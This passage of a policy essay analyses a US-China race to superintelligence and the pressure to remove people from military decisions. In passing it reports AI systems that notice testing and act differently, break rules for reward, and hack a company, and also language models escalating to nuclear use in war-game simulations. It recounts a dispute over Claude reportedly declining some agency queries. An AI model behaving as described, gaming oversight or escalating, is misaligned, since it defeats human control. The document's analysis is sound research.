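| Advocates' view, in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | Race |
| With the full dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | Race |
| With doubts about a decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Race, unless sure that the rival won't |
| With the gains from cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Hold back if the chance that the rival races is under 67% |
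| Katzke and Futerman | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 | Hold back if that chance is under 89% |

At those percentages, holding back and racing have the same expected value. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of their numbers means much, so the percentages are illustrations rather than estimates.

The table supports the critics' case less than they suggest. Lowering the payoff of a two-sided race from 2 to 1, to reflect greater danger, doesn't change what a selfish country should do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that after they lower the prize to 3, racing is no longer the dominant strategy. That's strictly correct, but a country with those payoffs never does worse by racing and does better if its rival races, so it would still race unless it was completely sure its rival wouldn't. Only the last change, which raises the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5, gives it a reason to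 hold back. Their table therefore relies more on cooperation bringing large benefits than on the dangers that take up much of their paper.

Katzke and Futerman instead value racing alone at only 2, against 10 for mutual restraint. They think that even a lone racer risks an attack from its rival, loss of control over its machines and the end of its own democracy. Their value of 2 may be too low, because the risk of losing control should be smaller for a country that has no close competitor and can take its time. Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma depends on whether a government that trusted its rival to hold back would still want to build superintelligence by itself, which neither side has settled.

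If the rival will race no matter what, most of the danger already exists, and racing might add little to it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on that case because they consider it unrealistic. They point out that governments have invested relatively little in the most advanced systems and that researchers still move between leading laboratories and countries, which would be unlikely in an all-out race. They also think a country that holds back makes its rival substantially less likely to race.

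That is a good reason to doubt that China would race regardless of what the United States did, but it isn't enough to show that China would stay out of a race that looked winnable. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could even drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence. Dung also co-authored that paper.

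### Theft, sabotage and war

More money and more chips would probably help a country reach superintelligence sooner if its rivals didn't react, but they do. Katzke and Futerman argue that a leader faces trouble whether or not it can keep its secrets.

If the leader's secrets leak, its spending on the race also advances its rival. A rival can steal a model's weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained AI system, and get the result of years of work at almost no cost. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale whose top level means that a company can withstand the best spies of a major state. Observers generally place AI companies at level 2 or 3, and the companies can't reach level 4 or 5 with a few months of quick fixes. Even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union.

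If the leader keeps its secrets, the rival sees that it is falling behind and can't catch up by stealing. If it also believes that the winner will dominate everyone, it has reason to attack the leader's data centres and chip factories before the project is complete. It might start with a cyberattack or conventional missiles and hope that the war stays limited. Tighter security could make an attack more tempting, because concentrating the project in one place makes it easier to destroy. It could also drive away the best researchers, few of whom want to work under constant surveillance.

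Katzke and Futerman see three ways for the leader to avoid this:

- **The rival hasn't noticed.** If China doesn't understand what superintelligence would mean, it won't attack. But then it isn't racing, and the United States has no race to win.
- **The leader hides its progress.** A project on this scale needs huge data centres and a great deal of electricity, and both are hard to conceal.
- **The rival expects to win.** It will then keep running instead of attacking. But that requires a very close contest, and in a very close contest the leader has no time to spare for safety.

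IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* analyses the arguments for and against each step. It treats as a separate premise, needing its own defence, that China fears a US monopoly on superintelligence would oust the Communist Party or end China's status as a great power.

Rendall and colleagues are less sure than Katzke and Futerman that a race would lead to a preventive war. Superintelligence is still a theoretical possibility, many leaders will dismiss it as science fiction, and an attack might not destroy the programme. Above all, they find it hard to picture either country going to war with a nuclear power over what looks like harmless computer research. They would worry much more if one side could see that the other's systems had begun an intelligence explosion. They note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis to stop a shift in power. A race would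 also add to the tension over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

One argument for racing is that speed makes war less likely. Sarah Kreps, writing in the same RAND collection as Fearon, holds that the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI, when nobody knows who is ahead and leaders can easily miscalculate. If so, shortening that period would help, but only if the arrival of AGI makes the balance of power clearer. Moving faster also leaves less time for negotiation. Another contributor, Miles Brundage, expects that rapid development will lead companies to cut corners and could end in accidents, misuse or war.

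Katzke and Futerman's dilemma has a gap, because a thief who steals a model still needs chips to run it and skill to improve it. China is short of advanced chips, so the United States could lose its secrets and still stay ahead by running far more copies. Racing may well improve the odds of finishing first, but it is much less clear that it improves the odds of finishing far enough ahead to dominate, and doing so without a war.

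### Can a lead buy safety?

Aschenbrenner wrote that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", as Rendall and colleagues quote him, because the country in front could "cash in" some of its lead by slowing down to work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. He proposed that the United States offer China a deal once American victory was certain. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept safety rules and a ban on spreading the technology.

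Fast progress might also help alignment directly. Researchers learn more from studying powerful systems than weak ones, and a capable system could do alignment research itself. OpenAI planned to build an automated alignment researcher but disbanded the team working on it in 2024.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that alignment research needs advanced systems but deny that racing helps this research. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers who would have had twelve months with a system before its successor arrived have only six. With half the time at each level of capability, they will have learned less by the time they reach the most dangerous level. Competition also draws people and computing power away from safety, because companies get ahead by using them to make their systems more capable.

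Much safety research is useful only to a developer that can stop. Engineers test a system for dangerous abilities so that, if they find any, the company can delay the system or switch it off. A company in a race may not dare to do either. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing weakens this ability to hold back, which they call "capability restraint", a term they take from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith.

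Alignment would also solve only part of the problem. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five ways in which advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and only the first requires a misaligned system:

- AI with goals of its own takes over.
- Whoever controls an obedient AI uses it to dominate the world.
- A state starts a war to stop its rival from getting AGI.
- A series of smaller disruptions brings down institutions that depend on one another.
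- People hand over decisions bit by bit, because competition rewards it, until nobody is in charge any more.

Stopping a preventive war takes a political agreement rather than better engineering, and diplomats and legislatures don't speed up at the same rate as computers.

Aschenbrenner's plan also depends on which government is in power when it has to be carried out. Rendall and colleagues observe that the Trump administration wants global AI dominance but has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would be aligned. Trump has conceded the need for care, but the plan would require deliberately giving up part of a lead, and a government that has spent years warning that every month counts may find that hard.

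### How careful can the leader afford to be?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of this choice. Each team has a level of capability and picks a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*. The team with the highest score builds the AI, and the project succeeds with probability equal to that team's *s* and otherwise ends in disaster.

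A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. The team doesn't mind who wins if *e* = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* = 1.

Take two teams that know each other's capability, and let the leader be ahead by *D*. The leader would like to be as safe as possible without giving the other team a reason to overtake it. For any safety level *s* that the leader picks, the runner-up has two options:

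- It can let the leader win. The leader succeeds with probability *s*, and the runner-up values that success at 1 − *e*, so this option is worth *s*(1 − *e*).
- It can overtake. To do so it has to cut its own safety to just below *s* − *D*, so this option is worth about *s* − *D*.

The runner-up stays behind as long as *s* − *D* is no greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ *D*/*e*. The leader can therefore maintain a safety level of *D*/*e*, or complete safety if its lead is at least as large as the enmity.

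Suppose the lead is 0.3. With enmity at its maximum of 1, the leader can choose a safety level of at most 0.3 without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake, and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader can raise safety to at most 0.6, and the chance of disaster drops to 40 per cent. If the leader chose complete safety at this lower level of enmity, the runner-up would overtake, because it would get about 0.7 by doing so and only 0.5 by staying behind.

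Aschenbrenner is partly right, then, since a bigger lead does increase safety in this model. But lower enmity increases it too. For a leader with a lead of 0.3 at full enmity, either doubling the lead to 0.6 or halving the enmity cuts the risk to 40 per cent. Export controls that hold the rival back may widen the lead, but they also make the rival more hostile, and if lead and hostility grow in proportion, the leader is no safer. Telling the public that the survival of the free world is at stake has a similar drawback, because it amounts to setting *e* close to 1.

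Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the risk when each team's capability is random, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. At maximum enmity, their formulas give a 67 per cent chance of disaster for two teams and 83 per cent for five, because the gap between the best two teams is usually smaller when there are more competitors. If the two teams know neither their own capability nor each other's, the risk falls to 50 per cent. On this reasoning, spying on a rival's laboratories could make everyone less safe, because a government that knows exactly how close its rival is can work out how much safety it must give up to win.

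These percentages are not forecasts. A lead of 0.3 in the model doesn't correspond to any number of months, and the model assumes that each added unit of safety slows a team by the same amount. Armstrong and colleagues mention several refinements they left out, including uncertainty about who is ahead, enmity that varies between teams, and a race that unfolds step by step. They also exclude enmity above 1, which would describe a team that prefers a disaster to its rival's success. In the model, teams can't steal from each other, bomb each other or sign a treaty. Every team also understands the danger perfectly, whereas real developers disagree about it. Rendall and colleagues expect the least cautious developer to determine the outcome.

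The model also assumes that everybody races. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, RAND, 2025) uses the other standard approach, in which the players choose whether to race at all. In its basic form, a prisoner's dilemma gives the players only two options, so it can't show how a larger lead or less hostility would change the precautions they take. In both approaches, sensible choices by each party lead to a worse result than the parties could have reached by agreement. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, RAND, 2026) adds dangers that build up over time, such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of the technology, and finds that these could create the conditions for cooperation.

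### Is losing worse than the added risk?

During the Cold War some Americans said "Better dead than Red". Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, fear that officials could reason the same way about AI and accept "a double-digit risk of losing control" rather than fall behind. The physicist Arthur Compton took the opposite view when he discussed the possibility that the first atomic bomb test would destroy the earth's atmosphere. He said slavery under the Nazis would be better than a chance of "drawing the final curtain on mankind".

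Even a careful government could choose to build superintelligence despite the risk. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States is about to build it and puts the chance of losing control of it at 10 per cent. The United States also thinks that, if it stops, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence and then either lose control of it or dominate the United States. If American leaders regard these two outcomes as equally bad, they will build, because building carries a 10 per cent risk and stopping carries a 20 per cent risk.

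The example is useful because its conclusion is so easy to reverse. It leaves out war, and if the project also carries a 15 per cent chance of provoking a ruinous one, the total risk of building rises to 23.5 per cent (1 − 0.9 × 0.85) and stopping becomes the safer choice. It also treats human extinction and Chinese domination as equally bad. A government that considers extinction more than twice as bad, and expects China to keep control of its own system, should stop even without the risk of war. An agreement that brought the chance of a Chinese superintelligence below 10 per cent would also make stopping the better choice. Katzke and Futerman give most weight to such an agreement because it doesn't require any government to care about humanity more than about itself.

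So the premise depends on probabilities that nobody knows, above all the chance of losing control. Rendall and colleagues report that 40 per cent of the AI researchers in the 2023 expert survey saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043. Today's systems already give some cause for concern, because they can often tell when somebody is testing them and sometimes behave differently as a result. Rendall and colleagues also cite evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of a reward, including investigations published in August 2026 into how OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. This is evidence that alignment is unfinished, but it doesn't show that a superintelligence would take over. Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence in 2023, concluded that it was hard to be extremely confident either that the danger was large or that it didn't exist.

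That uncertainty does little to support the case for racing, because if superintelligence would give a decisive advantage, the risks of building it are greater as well as the rewards. A system that could overwhelm every army in the world could do the same to the army of the country that built it.

Victory might also destroy the American democracy that the United States was racing to protect. The people in control of an American superintelligence, perhaps one company or one part of the security establishment, would have the same overwhelming advantage over other Americans as over China. Katzke and Futerman think that this would make a coup far more likely, and that democracy would then survive only through the goodwill of a few individuals. They note that Aschenbrenner hoped to rely on "the wisdom of the Framers" of the American constitution. The framers divided power among institutions that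 could check one another, but it isn't obvious how a legislature would check a machine stronger than every army. Perhaps somebody could design a superintelligence that refuses illegal orders, but a crash programme under military secrecy is a poor setting for that work, since the public would have no say and the designers would have little time.

Losing may still be unacceptable. A Chinese government that controlled a superintelligence would also have unlimited power, with fewer institutions to resist it. Most Americans would reasonably prefer to take their chances with their own government. That preference justifies racing only if the sole alternative is losing, and there are others. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum favour international cooperation and consider deterrence, under which states threaten to sabotage any rival that gets too close to superintelligence. Frelinger and Mueller (2026),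 in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare its forces to counter an enemy's AI, so that it can avoid a strategic disaster whatever course AGI takes. They would not try to win the race or slow it.

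## War: when speed pushes people out of the decision

Nobody has built a superintelligence, but machines only have to be faster than an army's officers for the army to hand its decisions to them. Elsa Kania (2017), in *Battlefield Singularity*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, found that some thinkers in the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, expect a "singularity" on the battlefield, the point at which combat moves too fast for humans to make the decisions. The term is borrowed from the technological singularity, but the military version assumes much less, because fast software could bring it about even if that software were limited in other ways.

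In a 2017 article for the U.S. Naval Institute, the retired Marine general John Allen and the AI entrepreneur Amir Husain called the same prospect "hyperwar", "a type of conflict where human decision making is almost entirely absent". They had in mind the OODA loop, the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting that the US Air Force colonel John Boyd used to describe combat. The article includes two short stories about attacks on an American destroyer. In the first, the crew can't react fast enough to a swarm of drones, and the captain abandons ship. In the second, set in 2027, an automatic cyber defence detects the attack in time, and the captain launches a swarm of autonomous drones that saves the ship. He realizes afterwards that nearly every step that needed a human had put the ship at risk. The stories show what Allen and Husain feared, but they are not evidence that it will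 happen.

### The argument from speed

Suppose machines need 90 seconds to find a target, pass on its position and aim a weapon, and an officer needs another 30 seconds to decide whether to fire. The officer's decision takes up a quarter of the two minutes. If engineers make the machines ten times faster, the cycle shrinks to 39 seconds, and the same 30-second decision takes up 77 per cent of it. An army that removes the officer needs only 9 seconds and fires 30 seconds before an equally equipped enemy that keeps one. If the enemy expects this, it removes its officer too, and the two sides are equally fast again, but with no person on either side deciding whether to fire.

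This is a security dilemma played out in seconds, and it depends on the assumption that the faster side wins. But speed matters only where the enemy can use the time. The assumption is therefore good for a ship under missile attack but poor for an air force that plans to bomb a bridge. A lawyer can spend an hour reviewing the strike without losing the target, because the bridge can't move and the aircraft need more than an hour to arrive anyway. Allen and Husain extend their argument from single engagements to whole campaigns, where they expect faster command to "consistently dominate", but they offer little support for this.

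### Approval, veto and the rubber stamp

Officials who promise human control can mean very different things by it. A weapon with a person "in the loop" fires only after somebody approves that particular strike, while one with a person "on the loop" fires unless somebody stops it. Kania reports that PLA theorists have taken up this distinction, and that some expect commanders to end up on the loop, with ultimate authority but without taking part in each decision. An officer can also be formally in the loop while approving every strike too fast to judge any of them.

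A human veto is useful only if there is time to use it. Patriot, an American air-defence system, operated largely in automatic mode during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. It misidentified a British jet as a missile and shot it down, and ten days later it shot down an American jet. Three airmen died in total. Operators could have intervened, but a Pentagon advisory board later found that they had been trained to trust the software.

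The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, revised in 2023, allows all three arrangements. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but not a person's approval for each strike.

### Lavender

The best-known account of people approving targets without judging them comes from Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call published an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They described a system called Lavender, which scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. The officers said it marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to check that the target was a man, although the army knew from a sample that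 the system was wrong in roughly 10 per cent of cases. The officers also said the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each low-ranking militant.

If the 10 per cent error rate held for the whole list, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people. At 20 seconds a name, one officer could have reviewed all 37,000 in 206 hours, about five weeks of full-time work. Checking the target's sex would have caught some wrongly marked women but hardly any wrongly marked men.

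The Israeli army denied the central claim. It said that it doesn't use an AI system to identify militants or predict who is one, that the system is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently. Nobody outside the army has been able to settle the matter. The six officers were anonymous, but they gave specific and partly self-incriminating details. Even if the system is a database, analysts could still have relied on its output.

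Lavender is a poor example of the argument from speed. Hamas had no faster targeting software to beat, and many of the strikes hit men at home at night, where a longer review would often have brought little disadvantage. The officers instead described pressure from commanders who kept demanding more targets, and people can also lose control of decisions when they have too many to review.

### Maven

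The American equivalent is older and much better documented. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to teach software to recognize objects in drone video. Google worked on it until its employees protested in 2018. The data company Palantir now builds the Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, radar tracks and intelligence reports on a single map, suggests targets and lets an officer send one to a unit that can strike it.

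In *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), Emelia Probasco of CSET reported that about 20 people using Maven in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the output of a targeting cell that had employed more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps aimed to make 1,000 decisions an hour on which targets to pursue or dismiss. Divided among 20 people, that leaves 72 seconds for each decision. That is enough for some targets, such as a rocket launcher in an empty field, but others, such as a building that might hold a family, need much more time, and an average can't show whether they get it.

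Maven was also used in its first big war in 2026. The Washington Post reported in March that the system, with Anthropic's language model Claude built into it, suggested and ranked targets for the American attack on Iran, in which US forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. But planners usually prepare the opening strikes of a war long in advance, so the rate of bombing doesn't show how long anyone spent on each target. The reports show that AI helped produce a very large number of targets quickly, but they don't show that officers had stopped judging them.

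Great-power rivalry explains why the Pentagon started Maven better than it explains where the software was used, because once a tool has been funded, commanders use it in whatever war they are fighting. The 2017 Pentagon memo that set up the project justified it by the need to keep an advantage over increasingly capable competitors. US forces then used the software in Iraq, Syria and Iran, against enemies that could not match it.

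### "Speed wins"

The clearest official statement of the argument from speed is a six-page AI strategy that Pete Hegseth signed on 9 January 2026 as head of what the Trump administration now calls the Department of War. It describes military AI as a race five times. In it the Department of War (2026) declares that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Hegseth was therefore telling his commanders to accept systems that might not do what people intend.

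The strategy turns this judgement into rules:

- The Department wants to field new AI models within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a main criterion for buying them.
- A "Barrier Removal Board" meets every month and can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. The strategy lists testing and certification among the areas in which staff must eliminate "blockers".
- Project leaders report every month on how fast they deploy. The strategy sets no comparable measure of errors or accidents.
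- Military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a review of their funding.

One of the strategy's seven leading projects, Agent Network, will develop AI agents for battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to hitting it. The strategy doesn't discuss who approves a strike, and it doesn't remove any existing requirement for approval. The 2023 directive is a separate document, but Hegseth also ordered officials to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the strategy.

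This strategy is the best evidence so far that talk of a race changes what an army does, because the race is the stated reason for cutting the time spent on testing. It is weaker evidence about any particular rival, since the unclassified text refers only to "adversaries" and "the enemy" and never names China. Hegseth also had other motives. In the same document he attacks diversity programmes and "bureaucratic barriers", which he might have wanted to cut even without rivals. The strategy is also only an order, and soldiers may not trust a system that nobody has had time to test enough to use it.

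### Anthropic's two refusals

The strategy also gave officials 180 days to write "any lawful use" into every AI services contract. This led to a dispute with Anthropic, whose models were already in use on the Department's classified networks. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* cites an Al Jazeera report that US forces had used Claude in the January operation that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro.

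Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reconstructs the events from a later court opinion. On 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei, the company's head, and gave him three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. Amodei refused on the 26th. On 3 March Hegseth declared Claude a "supply chain risk", a label the government normally reserves for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. Three days later the Department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

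Removing them took longer than that. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that on 11 September the Department was still preparing to move the last of its classified AI work to other models. In the meantime, the Department used Claude in the war with Iran.

Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite rulings, because Hegseth had relied on two laws. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the designation under one of them. She found that the government had wanted to make a public example of the company and had violated its freedom of speech. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the law in the San Francisco case requires the supplier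 to have a bad motive, and the appeals court accepted that Anthropic had none. But the court read the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, as requiring only a reasonable fear that the product might fail.

The Department feared that Claude might refuse to cooperate in the middle of an operation and that people would die as a result. It had modest evidence for this: Claude had declined to answer questions from some researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had once objected that a possible operation would break its terms. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that Anthropic later resolved the refusals, and that the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the model after delivery. Judge Karen Henderson wrote in dissent that the law doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of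 restrictions", as quoted in ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

The designation still stands. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The administration urged the court on 18 November to refuse (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it has overturned three major rulings in the executive's favour since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

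Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said on television that week that the Department doesn't use Claude for "war activities". Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him complaining that Anthropic's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development. Those restrictions are much broader than the two prohibitions in the court's opinion. If Michael is right, Anthropic was refusing to allow ordinary military uses. But if the opinion lists every restriction, the Department punished a supplier for refusing just two uses, including killing without human control, which the Department has never announced as a goal.

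OpenAI's case makes the Department's position harder to understand. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI said in July that its contracts with the Department bar the use of its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems" or for mass domestic surveillance. If OpenAI's description is accurate, the Department can accept limits very close to the ones it punished Anthropic for, and that quarrel was more about who interprets the limits, and about Anthropic's public criticism, than about a military need to remove people from decisions.

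### What the PLA writes and what it buys

Chinese military writing gives the argument from speed more prominence than American doctrine did before 2026. Pollpeter and Kerrigan (2021) surveyed 52 articles from outlets linked to the Communist Party, the government and the PLA, and described a concept of "intelligent warfare" on battlefields dominated by AI and autonomous weapons. In the writings Kania studied, machines do most of the fighting while people plan, administer and command.

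Kania traces this thinking partly to 2016, when Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. The victory led to high-level PLA seminars, and some strategists concluded that a machine could also out-think a general. The other main influence was the Pentagon's plan, in the mid-2010s, to offset rivals' strengths with AI and robotics. PLA researchers followed the plan closely and feared a "generational gap" between the two forces. American analysts then read the Chinese articles and warned Washington, so each side believed the other was about to automate partly because of how the other had reacted to it.

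A military that wants fast machines may still not trust them. PLA commanders dislike delegating even to junior officers, and they have used modern communications to bypass the chain of command and direct small units themselves. Such commanders might welcome AI because it would reduce their reliance on poorly trained subordinates, or they might refuse to give a machine decisions they won't leave to a captain. The PLA also answers to the Communist Party, which wants no armed system outside its control. Kania mentions that the Chinese company Tencent shut down two chatbots after they generated criticism of the Party.

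The Chinese military's purchases show serious interest in AI. In a 2025 study, CSET counted 2,857 AI-related contracts that the military awarded in 2023 and 2024. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University claimed the same year that their system, running on a DeepSeek model, had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job that takes human planners 48 hours. Nobody has confirmed the claim, and assessing scenarios is very different from firing weapons. Procurement records don't show whether an officer must approve what the software proposes. Kania (2020), in *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation*, warned that outsiders struggle to evaluate weapons that China advertises as autonomous, many of which build on its older drones and missiles.

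### Jamming in Ukraine

In the war in Ukraine, both sides jam the radio links between pilots and drones so heavily that pilots lose many small attack drones in the last few hundred metres before the target. Russian and Ukrainian engineers have therefore built drones that lock on to a target the pilot has chosen and fly the final stretch alone. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in 2025 that autonomous guidance raises the share of drones that reach their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. At the midpoints of those ranges, a unit needs on average about seven drones per hit without the guidance and one or two with it.

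An army fighting for survival can hardly refuse that, and armies have adopted it without needing a theory of hyperwar. Allen and Husain also foresaw this pressure, listing jamming among the drawbacks of remote control. The person still chooses the target but can no longer call off the attack if, for example, a civilian walks into view. The longer the final stretch, the more control the person gives up. That stretch lasts a few seconds for a small drone today, and could last an hour for one that searches an area by itself.

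Both armies also fly drones that a human pilot controls through a thin fibre-optic cable, which unrolls behind the drone and can't be jammed. The cable limits range and tangles in trees. Still, its use shows that competition under fire doesn't always push people out of the decision, and sometimes leads armies to improve the pilot's connection instead.

### Language models in a nuclear crisis

The danger is greatest with nuclear weapons, where a mistake would be worst. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race leaves less time to decide in a crisis, which might lead a state to let AI decide whether to launch. Nobody can test this with real countries, but researchers have put language models in charge of imaginary ones to see what the models do.

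The first well-known study was *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). In each simulation, copies of one model ran eight fictional nations, which chose over 14 turns from 27 actions ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack. The researchers tried five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, all now long out of date, in three scenarios. All five tended to escalate, even in the scenario that began without a conflict, and their nations built up arms against one another. Nuclear attacks were rare and came mostly from a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to behave well.

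Kenneth Payne of King's College London used newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played the leader of a nuclear-armed state. Every pair of models met six times and each model played a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The actions formed a ladder from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

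At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 20 of the 21 games. All-out attacks on the enemy's homeland were rare. No model surrendered or gave way to its opponent's demands, however badly it was losing, though models sometimes reduced the level of violence. Threats led opponents to escalate more often than to comply. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a fixed end but became far more aggressive when it knew a deadline was approaching.

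Twenty-one games is a small sample, but if each were an independent trial, 20 out of 21 would be compatible with a true rate of anywhere between 76 and nearly 100 per cent, and even the low end is alarming. The main weakness is that the rate describes only these games. Payne's scenarios began in a crisis between nuclear powers, and the escalation ladder offered many ways to go up. The models had nothing to lose, and they had been trained on a vast amount of writing in which strategists and novelists imagine nuclear war. With different instructions, they might have behaved differently. A simulation also can't reproduce the advisers, allies and frightened families around a real president, and no government is known to be planning to let a chatbot decide on a launch.

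Human players also use nuclear weapons more freely in games than leaders do in real life, so it would help to compare the models with people. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared how 214 national security experts and language models responded to a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The two groups broadly agreed on many choices, but the models could be more aggressive, and changes in the scenario affected them strongly. A later test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), covers arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons as well as escalation.

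The simulations are poor predictors of war, but they are evidence that an AI adviser can be a clever strategist without sharing the dread of nuclear weapons that has restrained leaders since 1945. Payne's models reasoned with some skill about deception, credibility and their opponents' beliefs, and they still escalated.

### Would machines judge better?

A serious argument for military AI is that people often make these decisions badly too. Soldiers shoot civilians out of fear, exhaustion and revenge. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that a robot could behave better because it doesn't have to fire first to protect itself. Software can also check every target against a list of hospitals and schools, and it doesn't skip checks because of fatigue. Fast automatic missile defences save lives and endanger hardly anyone, except when they mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile, as the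 Patriot system did.

Some of the evidence for this reply is weaker than its supporters think. Allen and Husain point to research in which judges decided appeals badly when their blood sugar was low. Critics later noticed that the cases didn't come up in random order, which may explain much of the effect. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 per cent of the time, and less than 30 per cent in snow. The software has probably improved since, but it would have to be tested in the conditions of the actual war to show that it beats people.

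A more accurate system can still do more harm if it makes more strikes possible. An army that attacks 100 targets and is wrong about 10 per cent of them makes 10 mistakes. If new software halves the error rate but lets the army attack 1,000 targets, the army makes 50. Whether greater accuracy saves lives therefore depends on whether commanders use it to select targets more carefully or to attack more of them.

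Rendall and colleagues grant that AI could make nuclear decisions more rational, but they doubt that rationality is all a crisis demands. They cite Payne's earlier argument that, in the Cuban missile crisis, a machine programmed to treat the other side as a rational actor might have made mistakes that American and Soviet officials avoided. An AI adviser would also inherit its designers' biases, and an enemy could try to manipulate it. Leaders with only minutes to absorb large amounts of AI analysis might rely on it more than usual, even though they would be less able to check it.

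Much of the reply still holds, because these objections apply only to handing the decision to AI. AI can still give the person who decides better information and more time. An early-warning system that recognizes a false alarm two minutes sooner gives a president two more minutes to think, though an army that is told to race can just as easily use that time to shoot first.

### Promises on nuclear launch, and the talks in Geneva

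Most nuclear powers have no public plan to automate a launch. Britain, France and the United States said in 2022 that they would keep human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control these decisions. Russia has not joined any such statement.

These promises are hard to verify because inspectors, who can count missiles, cannot tell from outside whether a command system waits for a human. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep to the rule, and expect automation to appeal most to weaker states that are falling behind. Their precedent is the Soviet "dead hand", a system for retaliating even if a first strike had killed the leadership. By most accounts, though, the Soviet Union considered a fully automatic version and rejected it, leaving the final step to officers in a bunker. The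 promises also cover only the launch decision, so a president could keep them while deciding alone, based on a warning, a damage estimate and a list of options that AI had prepared in four minutes.

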